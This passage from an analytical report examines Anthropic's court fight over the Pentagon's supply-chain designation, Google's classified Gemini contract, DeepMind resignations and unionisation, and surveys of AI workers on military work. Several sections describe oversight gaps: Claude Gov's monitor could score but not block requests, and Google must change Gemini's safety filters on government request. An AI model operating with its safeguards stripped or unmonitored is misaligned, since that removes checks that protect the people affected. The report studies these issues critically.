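The last point is less damaging than it looks, because an agency might use a model to find software flaws and still not want it in a targeting system. The change in Michael's account is harder to excuse. Lin's description of what Anthropic can and cannot do to a deployed model comes from the company's own executives. But the government offered no evidence against it, even though its staff and contractors test each new model before using it.

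Lin ruled partly for Anthropic, but she rejected its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude. Government lawyers had conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid all contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

### The appeals ruling

The Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it. The 2018 law is broader, since it covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but said that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic had pointed out that it had no remote kill switch. The judges replied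 that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use models that "remain trapped in amber".

They also disagreed with Lin about motive, at least for this designation. In their view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential contract term, not because it campaigned for AI regulation. They had "no quarrel" with her reading of the narrower law, so the two courts could agree that Anthropic was not a saboteur and still reach opposite results.

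Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate" must mean something deceptive because it appears in a list with "sabotage", and that Congress never meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on its product. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

Her warning matters for AI safety more generally because any company that trains a model to refuse certain requests has, in a sense, shaped it to deny some of its functions. The defence secretary would still have to find a risk to national security before excluding the company, but the majority left him broad discretion. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) of the uncertainty this creates for contractors.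 Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. In the majority's favour, Congress did use broader language in 2018 than it had in 2010, and courts usually assume that a change in wording reflects a change in meaning.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted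 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

### What the refusal cost

Hegseth had spelled out the punishment before Anthropic refused, so the company must have known that refusing could lose it money. It stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million and, by its own estimate, far more from customers who also work for the government. It told Lin's court that if all the measures took effect, it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected with the Pentagon, and that its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars".

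Companies suing over their losses have reason to estimate them generously. Four days before the company sued, Amodei had told customers that the vast majority of them were unaffected. That doesn't contradict the company's estimate, because he was describing only the narrow letter, while the estimate also covered Hegseth's sweeping post. The size of the sacrifice depends heavily on which order is counted. Some of the harm was real. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Lin's injunction stopped most of the measures after four weeks.

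Anthropic also gained from the dispute. Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store, and the government told the court that the company's revenue and valuation had grown since. Lin gave this growth little weight because it came after her injunction. A company that ends up richer may still have taken a serious risk, so its sincerity should be judged by what it expected at the time.

Michael Spence's condition for a costly signal is that an insincere company would have lost too much by sending it. Anthropic's refusal may not have met this condition. The company had sold itself for years as the careful AI developer, and Amodei had just defended his red lines in a long essay and a newspaper interview. Backing down in public could have lost it customers, recruits and staff, so even a management that cared only about money might have refused and hoped that the courts would block the punishment.

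Anthropic's conduct in private is better evidence. By Michael's own account, the company was already defending its red lines at the meeting in December 2025, before the press took up the dispute and when a quiet compromise would have done little harm to its reputation. Publicity alone is therefore an unlikely motive. The refusal is fairly good evidence that Anthropic meant what it said about these two uses. It is much weaker evidence about the company's other promises, including its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules for dangerous models that it changed in the same year.

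### Venezuela, Iran and what Anthropic could see

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to press reports that Anthropic submitted to the appeals court, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Michael gave a similar account, in which an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude for a sensitive operation abroad. He wrote that this raised "material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working.

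The episode bears on Amodei's claim in February that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations". The company suggested that the exchange was a misunderstanding, and nobody disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon, before the designation, that he had no objection to this use. Lin could not tell from the record whether the executive's worry was moral, legal or technical. Amodei's claim may be accurate, since asking a question is not the same as objecting. But his statement left out an incident that he knew the Pentagon was complaining about, and a reader would have assumed that nothing of the kind had happened.

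The Intercept cites a March Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". The Intercept says this happened despite Hegseth's ban, though he had allowed six months for the changeover. Fox News reported that the military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict, without naming Claude, and said that humans made the final decisions.

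If these reports are right, Claude helped to choose what to bomb in the same weeks that much of the public admired Anthropic for standing up to the Pentagon. The company had not broken its word, since neither exception covers targeting with a human in charge, but people who thought it opposed AI in warfare had misunderstood it. Amodei wrote on 5 March that his most important priority was ensuring that troops kept their tools "in the middle of major combat operations". Supporters of military work can find this admirable, because he put soldiers ahead of his dispute with their commanders.

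The more difficult criticism uses Amodei's own argument about reliability. If Claude makes too many mistakes to pick targets alone, its mistakes also matter when a person approves its picks. That person is a safeguard only if they have the time and information to notice the mistakes, and Anthropic could not check whether they did. Amodei admitted to Bloomberg that he did not know whether the military had used Claude in the strike that killed the Iranian schoolchildren.

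His ignorance resulted from how the system worked. Claude Gov had a monitor that gave each request a risk score, but the monitor could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores or read what military users typed. Lin described the usage policy as a "purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. This supports what OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan said in March about Anthropic's reliance on usage policies, although Anthropic had also trained the model to follow human values.

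The facts that helped Anthropic in court also weaken its claim to have had effective safeguards. It defeated the charge that it was a potential saboteur by proving that it could not see or control what the Pentagon did with Claude, which means it could not have known whether anyone had crossed its red lines. Amodei was careful to write only that Anthropic would not "knowingly" supply a product that endangered people. The contract terms Anthropic was fighting for still had some value. Officials who respect contracts would have obeyed them, and an insider who saw a violation could have cited a clear rule, but enforcement depended almost entirely on the Pentagon.

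### The leaked message

A few hours after the events of 27 February, Amodei wrote to his staff much more angrily than he had spoken in public. The Information, a technology news site, published the message on 4 March, and Lin quoted from it. Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and said much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were telling people was "just straight up lies". He wrote that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump, because it supported AI regulation, and because it had "held our red lines with integrity".

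Amodei apologised the next day. He wrote that the company had not leaked the message, that he regretted its tone, and that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He did not say which of the message's claims he still believed.

The evidence supports some of these claims better than others. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising the Pentagon in public, rather than for failing to support Trump. The appeals judges rejected the idea that Anthropic's support for regulation was the reason. "Safety theater" was a harsh description from Anthropic, since its own classified model had a monitor that could not block anything. OpenAI's own employees pointed out large gaps in its published wording, but those gaps do not prove that anyone lied.

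The message also matters because it gave staff a different justification from the public one. Anthropic had said publicly that the dispute concerned two narrow uses and that it had "much more in common" with the Pentagon than it had differences, but its chief executive told staff that the company was the victim of a political vendetta. Each explanation could be partly true, and most managers speak more freely to colleagues than to customers. Still, employees then read that he had not meant what he told them, or at least had not said it carefully, and they had to decide which version to believe.

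### Staff opinion inside Anthropic

Very little is public about what Anthropic's employees thought. There seems to be no survey, petition or documented resignation over the Pentagon contract, either from employees who opposed any work with the military or from those who wanted to accept the Pentagon's terms. Employees of rival companies are more on the record, since some at OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The leak suggests that somebody with access to the message wanted outsiders to read it, but it is unknown whether that person was angry at Amodei or proud of him.

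The silence could mean that most employees agreed with the refusal, which is plausible because the company had turned down the uses that the signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" most feared. But an engineer could have supported the refusal, and rallied to the company when the president attacked it, while still disliking the earlier Palantir partnership and work on offensive cyber operations. Albert Hirschman's account of loyalty suggests that such a person would have put off complaining, and a colleague who sided with the Pentagon would have found it at least as hard to speak up. People who object to all military work may also have avoided Anthropic since 2024, or left without giving a public reason.

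## Google's classified contract and the DeepMind resignations, 2025–2026

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in 2014. Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that the sale depended on an explicit promise that the lab's AI would never serve military or weapons purposes. TIME also writes that DeepMind pledged never to work on military technology. The sale agreement does not seem to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the promise was legally binding or covered the rest of Google's use of the lab's inventions.

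That gap soon mattered, because Google Cloud sells AI that DeepMind developed, and its customers include armed forces. Even if DeepMind's researchers stayed away from military projects, Google could still sell their work to an army. In 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind workers signed a letter asking Google to drop its military contracts, which they thought broke the company's AI Principles.

Some of the lab's leaders had also made a personal promise, and a change in Google's policy could not release them from it. In the summer of 2018 they signed a pledge from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, to "neither participate in nor support" the making, trading or use of lethal autonomous weapons. The signatories included DeepMind as an organisation, its co-founders, and Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist. One of the co-founders, Demis Hassabis,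 was still DeepMind's chief executive when Google signed its classified contract with the Pentagon in 2026.

### The 2025 change to the AI Principles

On 4 February 2025, Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, announced revised AI Principles. The revision removed the 2018 list of applications that Google would not pursue, which had included weapons and surveillance that violates international norms.

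Hassabis and Manyika made the adversary argument. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security. They said Google would keep its work consistent with international law and human rights, and would judge each project by whether its benefits substantially outweighed its risks.

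This is a good reason for working with armed forces, but the 2018 Principles already allowed most such work. It supports dropping the ban on weapons only if democracies need Google's help with weapons in particular. Someone could argue that they do, but Hassabis and Manyika did not.

Hassabis later told DeepMind staff that the principles "haven't changed". Turner, a research scientist at the lab, thought this was plainly false, because Hassabis himself had announced the removal of the bans. Hassabis may have meant that Google still weighed benefits against harms, as the 2018 principles required, but those principles also banned weapons regardless of the benefits. Turner argues that a company adopts a principle so that it can't talk itself out of it later. On his last day, he pointed out the contradiction in an internal discussion channel, where he says many colleagues expressed disappointment.

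### The campaign to stop the contract

By early 2026 Google had accepted an any-lawful-use clause for the Pentagon's unclassified use of Gemini, its main AI model. It had not yet agreed to classified deployment when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February. Turner has given the most detailed account of the next two months inside Google. He includes dates, quotes some of his own messages and often says when he is guessing. But he ran the campaign he describes, resigned when it failed, and criticises by name several people whose private actions he could not see.

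Turner first objected to Google's business with the Department of Homeland Security. In January, the department's officers shot two people dead, and Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies in the department. Google had already ignored a large petition on the subject. He concluded that neither a sit-in nor the resignation of a hundred research engineers would change the mind of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, but that the threat of losing someone irreplaceable might.

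Dean was the obvious candidate. He helped lead the Gemini project, had publicly criticised immigration enforcement, and had signed the 2018 pledge. In Hirschman's terms, Turner wanted one person to back voice with a credible threat of exit. He thought a larger group would be easier to break up, because Google could offer the group's senior members large bonuses to stay and the others would then lose their nerve.

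On 26 February, the day before Anthropic's deadline, Turner posted a message in a DeepMind channel urging the industry to stand with Anthropic. More than 125 colleagues responded with a heart. He wrote to them privately because he understood that Google disapproved of organising in its large internal channels. Within a day or two, he had about 250 signatures on a petition asking Dean to fight for them. The New York Times later reported on the petition. Like Anthropic, it asked for protections only for Americans. Turner later regretted giving up protection for everyone else before negotiations had begun.

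In March a nonprofit called Protect Democracy organised a court brief in which AI professionals from rival labs supported Anthropic's lawsuits. Eighteen people from DeepMind signed, including eight whom Turner recruited. He also asked Dean, who signed publicly although Google had stayed silent. Google did not file a brief of its own, though Microsoft did.

The brief deepened some Pentagon officials' doubts about Google. On 18 March The New York Times reported that some officials were reluctant to rely on the company because it had dropped Project Maven in 2018. A former official said the signatures added to their worry that Google might agree to a deal and then back out again. Turner concludes that his campaign made the Pentagon hesitate. The Times report supports him on the brief's effect, but it relies on one former official, and his account of his own contribution is only an estimate.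 The hesitation may have hurt his cause, because a customer that expects its supplier to back out has a reason to insist on terms that give the supplier no veto. Google eventually accepted such terms.

Turner writes that throughout March, senior managers assured him that Google's leaders shared his concerns and would not sign an any-lawful-use deal. He wrote a memo explaining that he expected them to sign because Google had a lot of government business, faced antitrust cases, and had already given in on smaller matters, such as handing a student protester's information to immigration officials. They did sign. Nobody else seems to have publicly confirmed the managers' assurances, and the managers may have been sincerely guessing about talks they weren't part of. Even so, anyone who believed them in March and read about the contract in April had reason to doubt what they said afterward.

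Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March and brought a 25-page proposal for contract limits and oversight. He has not disclosed what Dean told him. On 1 April he wrote to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They referred him to colleagues, who said an answer would take months. He never received one, though he accepts there may have been a legitimate reason. Turner infers that Dean never threatened to resign, because he thinks such a threat would have won at least one binding limit. The inference is weak, since Dean could have pressed Pichai hard and failed.

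Turner got little help from outside Google. At a conference in Paris in February, he asked Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons for over a decade, to speak up for Anthropic. On stage, Russell called the Pentagon's threats an "extortion racket". The association Russell had founded, which was hosting the conference, promised to poll its members about a public statement. According to Turner, it never held the poll or made a statement. Russell may have raised the matter privately with people at Google, but if so, Turner did not hear of it.

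In late April more than 600 employees from DeepMind, Google Cloud and other divisions signed a letter to Pichai. More than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The letter asked Google to "reject any classified workloads", because the signatories saw no other way to guarantee that nobody would use its AI for serious harm. Their concern was reasonable, because a supplier can see little of such work. But the demand would have ruled out harmless secret work too. Turner signed although he did not think classified work was the right place to draw the line.

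The number of signers later grew to about a thousand. Nearly 4,000 had signed the Maven letter by May 2018, when Google had roughly half as many employees.

### What Google signed

The Information reported the contract in the last week of April. Turner heard about it from a group chat at 11:45 p.m. A DeepMind researcher who asked to remain anonymous told Nolan that Google had never clearly informed its staff that it was negotiating or had signed the contract, and many still did not know about it in early May. The researcher said it felt as if Google had made the deal "in the dark". In 2018 Google had at least held debates once staff found out about Maven.

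The contract allows the Pentagon to use Gemini for "any lawful purpose". It states that Google's technology "is not intended for" and "should not be used for" mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons without proper human supervision. This wording is weaker than a ban. Lawyers normally write "shall not" or "must not" to create an obligation, and "should not" to give advice. "Is not intended for" only describes the product, so a buyer who ignores it has not broken a promise to the seller.

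Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had also analysed OpenAI's contract, told Nolan that Google's terms were more permissive. The main differences, going by what is public about each contract, are these:

| Subject | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful purpose" |
| Domestic surveillance | The Pentagon accepts a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with purchased data | The technology "should not be used for" mass surveillance |
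| Autonomous weapons | The model will not direct weapons where law or policy requires human control | The technology "should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight |
| Safety filters | OpenAI says that it controls them fully | Google must change them if the government asks |

Suppose a Pentagon office asks Gemini to use purchased phone records to find where a group of protesters live. OpenAI's amended terms would probably forbid this kind of search. Google's terms only advise against it, so if the office could show that the search was lawful, Google would have no contractual ground to object. If Gemini refused the request, Google would, on Bullock's reading, have to remove whatever caused the refusal.

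The contracts differ less on weapons, because OpenAI's clause is binding but only as strict as existing law and Pentagon policy, while Google's is not binding. Either contract could allow the Pentagon to let a model choose targets if no rule required a human to choose them.

Bullock also warned that less of OpenAI's contract is public, and that the unpublished parts might undermine its assurances. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence and was disappointed that it had attracted less debate than OpenAI's. Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's hurried deal had been front-page news, and by late April a third company's contract was a less dramatic story.

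Turner was harsher in his comments on X. He wrote that Google had admitted it could not veto any use, had promised to modify its filters on request, and had added only "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". He had an obvious stake, but Bullock's analysis supports his claims about the filters and the lack of binding limits.

Turner adds that managers also reassured staff that the Pentagon would have only "API access", meaning that its software would send requests to Gemini without getting a copy of the model to modify. Turner doubts that these requests would go to a commercial data centre, because a commander would hardly send secret plans to one. He guesses that Google installs servers inside the military's own isolated network, which fits how classified networks usually work. If he is right, the managers' statement was technically true but gave staff the wrong impression that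 Google could see and check the requests.

### How Google defended the contract

Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and plans to continue. The DeepMind researcher complained to Nolan that the closest Google had come to responding, apparently in this same memo, did not explicitly acknowledge the agreement. Employees would have learned very little from the memo about why Google had accepted these particular terms.

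Nolan suggests Google could argue that most of its competitors had accepted similar wording and that refusing it carried serious legal and business risks. The risks were real in April, since the Pentagon had just tried to cut Anthropic off from much of its business, and Google sells far more to governments than Anthropic does. But it would have been awkward for Google to tell its staff both that it was proud of the work and that it had been afraid to refuse it.

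Hassabis offered a fuller defence, known mainly through Turner's critical account. He argued that Google has to work with governments if democratic values are to win out. Turner replies that a company can help a democracy without agreeing to everything its government asks, and that Google could have offered Gemini only for the uses it approved of. He admits that the Pentagon would have refused such an offer, and thinks Google should then have walked away. The disagreement is therefore about whether the military would be worse off without Gemini, given that OpenAI and xAI had already signed, and whether that loss would matter more than the precedent Google set by agreeing.

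Hassabis also cited Google's internal review, which weighs a project's benefits against its harms. Some evidence suggests this review can stop a project. Google reportedly stopped bidding for a drone contract, and Turner, who had good reason to belittle the company's procedures, credits an ethics review with "teeth". The episode suggests Google still turned down some weapons work after it removed the formal ban.

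A reviewer can assess a drone because the contract specifies its purpose, but an any-lawful-use contract covers intelligence summaries, supply planning and target selection, and nobody at Google will learn which of these the Pentagon has chosen. Google can estimate the benefits and harms of the whole arrangement before it signs, but it can't reject a particular use later. Turner therefore thinks that senior staff will never again have to face an uncomfortable case from the Pentagon in review.

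The last part of Hassabis's defence was that he could do more good as a trusted executive with a say in decisions. After Google bought DeepMind, he had spent years trying to give the lab a separate legal structure with a semi-independent board, but Pichai refused. Hassabis came to believe that such a board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". His position has some merit, because the members of an outside board may know little about the technology, and a chief executive can often outmanoeuvre them.

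However, an executive in the room faces the same pressure as a board member, and has shares, friendships and a career that depend on the company. Turner asks what Hassabis achieved by being in the room and finds no binding concession to the staff who objected. Turner concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but finds it hard to imagine much weaker terms. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, told Bloomberg that management had answered workers' concerns by asking them to trust the leadership. "But it's all left very broad," she said. Someone who trusted Hassabis because of the 2014 promise and the 2018 pledge had less reason to by May 2026.

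### Does the contract break the 2018 pledge?

Turner argues that Hassabis, Legg and Dean could not both keep the pledge and stay at Google, because they were building the best model they could for a military that wants autonomous weapons, and their company had given up its power to forbid that use. He thinks they should have explained how staying was consistent with the pledge, admitted they no longer held to it, or resigned.

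A signer could answer that Gemini is a general-purpose model, and that supplying it to an army is no more "support" for autonomous weapons than supplying computers or electricity. No public evidence shows that Gemini has directed an autonomous weapon. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan pointed out that today's language models are too large and slow to run on a drone, but he was more worried about the precedent for later models.

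But the signers promised neither to build such weapons nor to support their use, and Gemini can help choose targets from a data centre without running on a drone. If the Pentagon used it that way, the signers would probably never find out. The contract means they can no longer assure anyone that they are keeping the pledge, though it does not prove that any of them broke it.

Dean left Google in August 2026. Turner, who had publicly called on him to go, added a note to his essay welcoming the news and saying that Dean had honoured his pledge, but acknowledged that no public information connected the departure with the Pentagon. Dean had stayed for more than three months after the contract became public, and he might equally have left to found a company, or because a model was late and colleagues disagreed about what to do next. Anyone else who left Google's leadership that summer without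 citing the contract may also have had other reasons.

### The people who resigned over it

Turner found he could no longer work after Google signed the contract, and he left. He turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published his essay. AI researchers often get a large bonus for moving to a rival, so he gave up more than his salary. That makes his objection easier to believe, but it does not make his judgment of other people more accurate.

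When he published the essay, he knew of one other person who had left over the contract, René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for the security of Google's Android phone software. Mayrhofer wrote that "management has lost its moral compass" and was due to finish his notice period in August. He did not work at DeepMind, so objections to the contract extended beyond the lab with the pacifist founding promise.

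Liguori resigned in October. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power more efficiently through electrical grids. She began to question her job when she learned about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud and AI contract with Israel. The day after news of the Pentagon contract came out, she stopped working and took sick leave and holiday. She told Biddle that she could not stay at a company that was going to help kill people.

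Her resignation letter raised concerns well beyond military work. She wrote that she no longer expected the technology to have "a net positive impact on society", and that racing to deploy AI agents under present conditions was a terrible idea. She might eventually have left even if Google had cancelled the contract. Many resignations probably have mixed causes like this, which would be lost in a count of people who "quit over the Pentagon".

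The total number of resignations is unknown. In October the BBC reported that other staff had left or were preparing to leave, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Fewer people have publicly given the contract as their reason for leaving than the dozen or so who resigned over Maven, although the new contract allows far more than labelling drone video. Layoffs may have made protest riskier. Some employees may also have changed their minds about defence work since 2018, or decided that an argument Google's rivals had already lost was not worth their jobs.

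### A lifelong ban on criticism

Former DeepMind employees may also keep quiet because of their contracts. When Liguori left, she published the lab's employment agreement for researchers, which bars them for life from sharing negative opinions about DeepMind. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that Liguori looked for a similar clause at the other leading labs and found none as restrictive. "Criticism is not disparagement," Liguori told Steinhorn. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes growing frustration in the London office over legally binding limits on what staff may say.

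British law protects some whistleblowers whatever their contracts say. A researcher who properly discloses a crime or a danger to people's safety can usually rely on it. But an engineer who thinks a lawful military contract is immoral, or that executives misled staff about it, is mostly expressing an opinion. The public would need to hear such opinions to judge how the contract affected trust inside the lab.

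The clause could also affect safety culture less obviously. Employees can still report a dangerous model to a manager, but the manager has less incentive to respond, because an employee who gets no answer cannot easily take the complaint outside. James Reason thought that people report problems when they expect a prompt answer and no punishment, and staff who have agreed never to criticise their employer have some reason to doubt they will get either.

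Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now looking to amend the clause, including for people who have already signed it. She writes for a pro-labour newsletter and relies on Liguori and two anonymous employees who support a union. If she is right, Liguori's exit did more to help her colleagues speak up than most of their internal protests had. Hirschman worried that a protest loses its best advocates when they leave, but Liguori could publish the document only because she was ready to leave, and the colleagues who stayed may benefit.

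### The union campaign

In early May, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind's London office asked Google to recognise the CWU and another union, Unite, as their representatives. The two unions had already taken a case involving Google's British company to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that rules on recognition disputes, which published its decision in November 2025 (*CAC Outcome*, 2025). The CWU announced a 98% vote for the new request among its members at the lab, but the general staff had not voted (Nolan, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, 2026).

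The members wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI, and to restore the ban on weapons and surveillance that it had dropped in 2025. They also asked for an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. They planned "research strikes", in which staff would stop improving core products such as Gemini. A DeepMind employee writing for ZNetwork added a demand for assurances about redundancies caused by automation, so staff could vote for the union for reasons unrelated to military work.

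On 20 May Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a state-backed conciliation service. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) called this "an historic first", while Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) led with the rejection. The offer gave the two sides 20 working days to negotiate, which they could extend. If they failed to agree, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee to impose recognition.

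As of 1 December, a ballot was approaching. Steinhorn reports that the union would represent about 1,200 people if more of them voted for it than against, and that organisers hoped more than half would take part. Another union, Prospect, has gained the right to recruit in Google's British offices, including King's Cross in London, under a new law on workplace access (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

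The organisers think they have more bargaining power than most technology workers. DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace, and the lab has not laid anyone off in years, according to Steinhorn's sources. Employees who spoke to Nolan in the spring thought staff had lost much of their leverage since 2018. Both could be right, since a company may be much more worried about losing a few hundred specialists than about losing other engineers. The organisers also want to act soon, before managers can claim that AI can do the researchers' jobs.

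Winning the ballot may not give staff a say over military contracts. When DeepMind turned down the May request, it described the matter as bargaining over "pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). It now argues that a union could negotiate only on such subjects, not on which contracts the company accepts. The law largely supports this, because recognition imposed by the committee normally covers pay, hours and holidays unless both parties agree to more. The right to refuse an assignment is the demand most likely to succeed, since it concerns an employee's own working conditions. It would let someone like Liguori stay at DeepMind without working on a military project, but Google could still sell the Pentagon the model her colleagues built.

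## What surveys and hiring data show about recruiting and public trust

Surveys can also reach workers who don't feel strongly enough to sign a petition or take part in a union vote. Three surveys asked people who build AI or other software about military work, but all date from 2019 to 2021, before ChatGPT and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. There seems to be no public survey of AI workers on the subject from 2025 or 2026.

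### What AI workers said, 2019–2021

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The team contacted 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, and 524 (17%) replied. Each respondent saw two of three military uses, picked at random, and said whether they supported or opposed other researchers working on them.

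Between March and May 2020, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies to ask about their willingness to work on Pentagon-funded AI projects. Of these, 160 (4%) replied. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports that 38% felt positive about working on such a project, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative. Each respondent also read a description of one of five imaginary contracts. Two were for predicting extreme weather to help disaster relief, two were for augmented-reality headsets for soldiers, similar to the one Microsoft was then building, and one was for back-office work.

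RAND, an American research organisation, ran the largest survey, from December 2020 to April 2021. The survey compared software engineers at three big Silicon Valley companies with engineers at defence contractors and graduates of leading computer science departments. It received 1,178 replies, a response rate of 1.1% according to CSET.

| Survey | Question | A use with little opposition | A use with much more |
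|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Do you oppose other researchers working on this? | Military logistics: 6% strongly opposed | Lethal autonomous weapons: 58% strongly opposed |
| Aiken and colleagues | Would you work on this yourself? | Weather prediction for US disaster relief: 86% willing | Headsets for US soldiers: 42% willing |
| RAND | Are you comfortable with this? | Supply chains, disaster relief, intercepting drones: most comfortable | Lethal force without human supervision: 71% uncomfortable |

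In the 2019 survey, the share of researchers strongly opposed was 6% for logistics, 20% for surveillance tools and 58% for lethal autonomous weapons, with the same question asked about each. The headset figures are less reliable because only 19 people read about the American headset contract and 21 about the American disaster-relief contract. The percentages represent about eight and 18 people, respectively. The difference between humanitarian and battlefield work is statistically significant, but the 42% for the headset contract could easily be off by 20 points.

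These answers are hard to apply to the 2026 contracts. Respondents judged particular uses, but staff working under an any-lawful-use clause do not know which use the Pentagon has chosen. None of the three surveys seems to have asked about supplying a general-purpose model for any use the customer considers legal. Even in 2020, only 17% of those who answered CSET's question about project funding always knew where the money came from.

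The surveys are also a poor guide to how many people will leave. In 2019, 31% of the researchers said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Only about a dozen people had resigned from Google over Maven the year before. Resigning is harder than saying one would. Many employees may also believe they have not been asked to do the work they said they would refuse, because Google told its staff that Maven was "non-offensive", and AI companies today say their models will not direct autonomous weapons. A company's justification can therefore affect how many people leave, and if it turns out to be false, some of those who stayed may leave later.

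Zhang and colleagues also asked how much people trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Researchers working in the United States gave the US military 0.73, while the American public had given it 1.56 in a survey the year before. OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft were among the companies the researchers trusted most. In CSET's survey, more than three quarters of respondents trusted their own employer at least a fair amount to develop AI in the public's interest, but only a minority trusted American technology companies in general that much. Only 75 people answered, and nobody seems to have repeated the question since, so it is impossible to say whether the Pentagon contracts have reduced that trust.

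Low response rates could distort all these results. People with strong views may have been more likely to reply, and the 2019 respondents were more likely to work at universities than those who did not reply. CSET tried removing any mention of defence from its invitation and found no clear difference in the response rate. This is mildly reassuring, but people who replied may still hold different opinions from those who did not.

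### People who want defence work

RAND found little sign that the tech workforce was hostile to the armed forces. *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley* (Edwards, 2022) reports that nearly 90% of participants thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies against aggression. More than three quarters of each group considered Russia and China serious threats. About a third of the Silicon Valley engineers were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI, according to i-HLS's *AI for Military Uses*. The engineers were comfortable with using force to intercept drones, the kind of work OpenAI chose for its first partnership with a weapons company.

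When Aiken and colleagues asked for the best reason to take Pentagon work, about 65% of those who answered wrote something about doing good, most often for their country, and some mentioned protecting its citizens. Respondents who were shown a list of benefits most often picked interesting problems, then access to unusual resources such as data and computing power. Just under half picked the chance to influence the Pentagon, which appealed most to people who already liked the idea of working for it. So the promise of influence, which Microsoft and OpenAI both used, probably encourages supporters more than it wins over critics.

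The argument about adversaries also worked mainly on people who already felt positive about Pentagon projects. Of this group, 40% said a greater foreign threat would make them more willing to work on such projects, against 9% of those who felt negative. The critics were more interested in administrative or non-combat work. A recruiter may therefore do better to tell a sceptical engineer exactly what she would be building than to talk about China.

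People who had worked on Pentagon projects were more positive than those who had not. Experience may have reassured them, or people who approved of the military may have been more likely to take such jobs. Few people in Silicon Valley have much contact with the armed forces. Fewer than 2% of RAND's respondents there had served, compared with almost 20% at defence contractors. Lack of contact could explain some of the distrust, though veterans may also have better-informed reasons to worry about how officers will use a tool.

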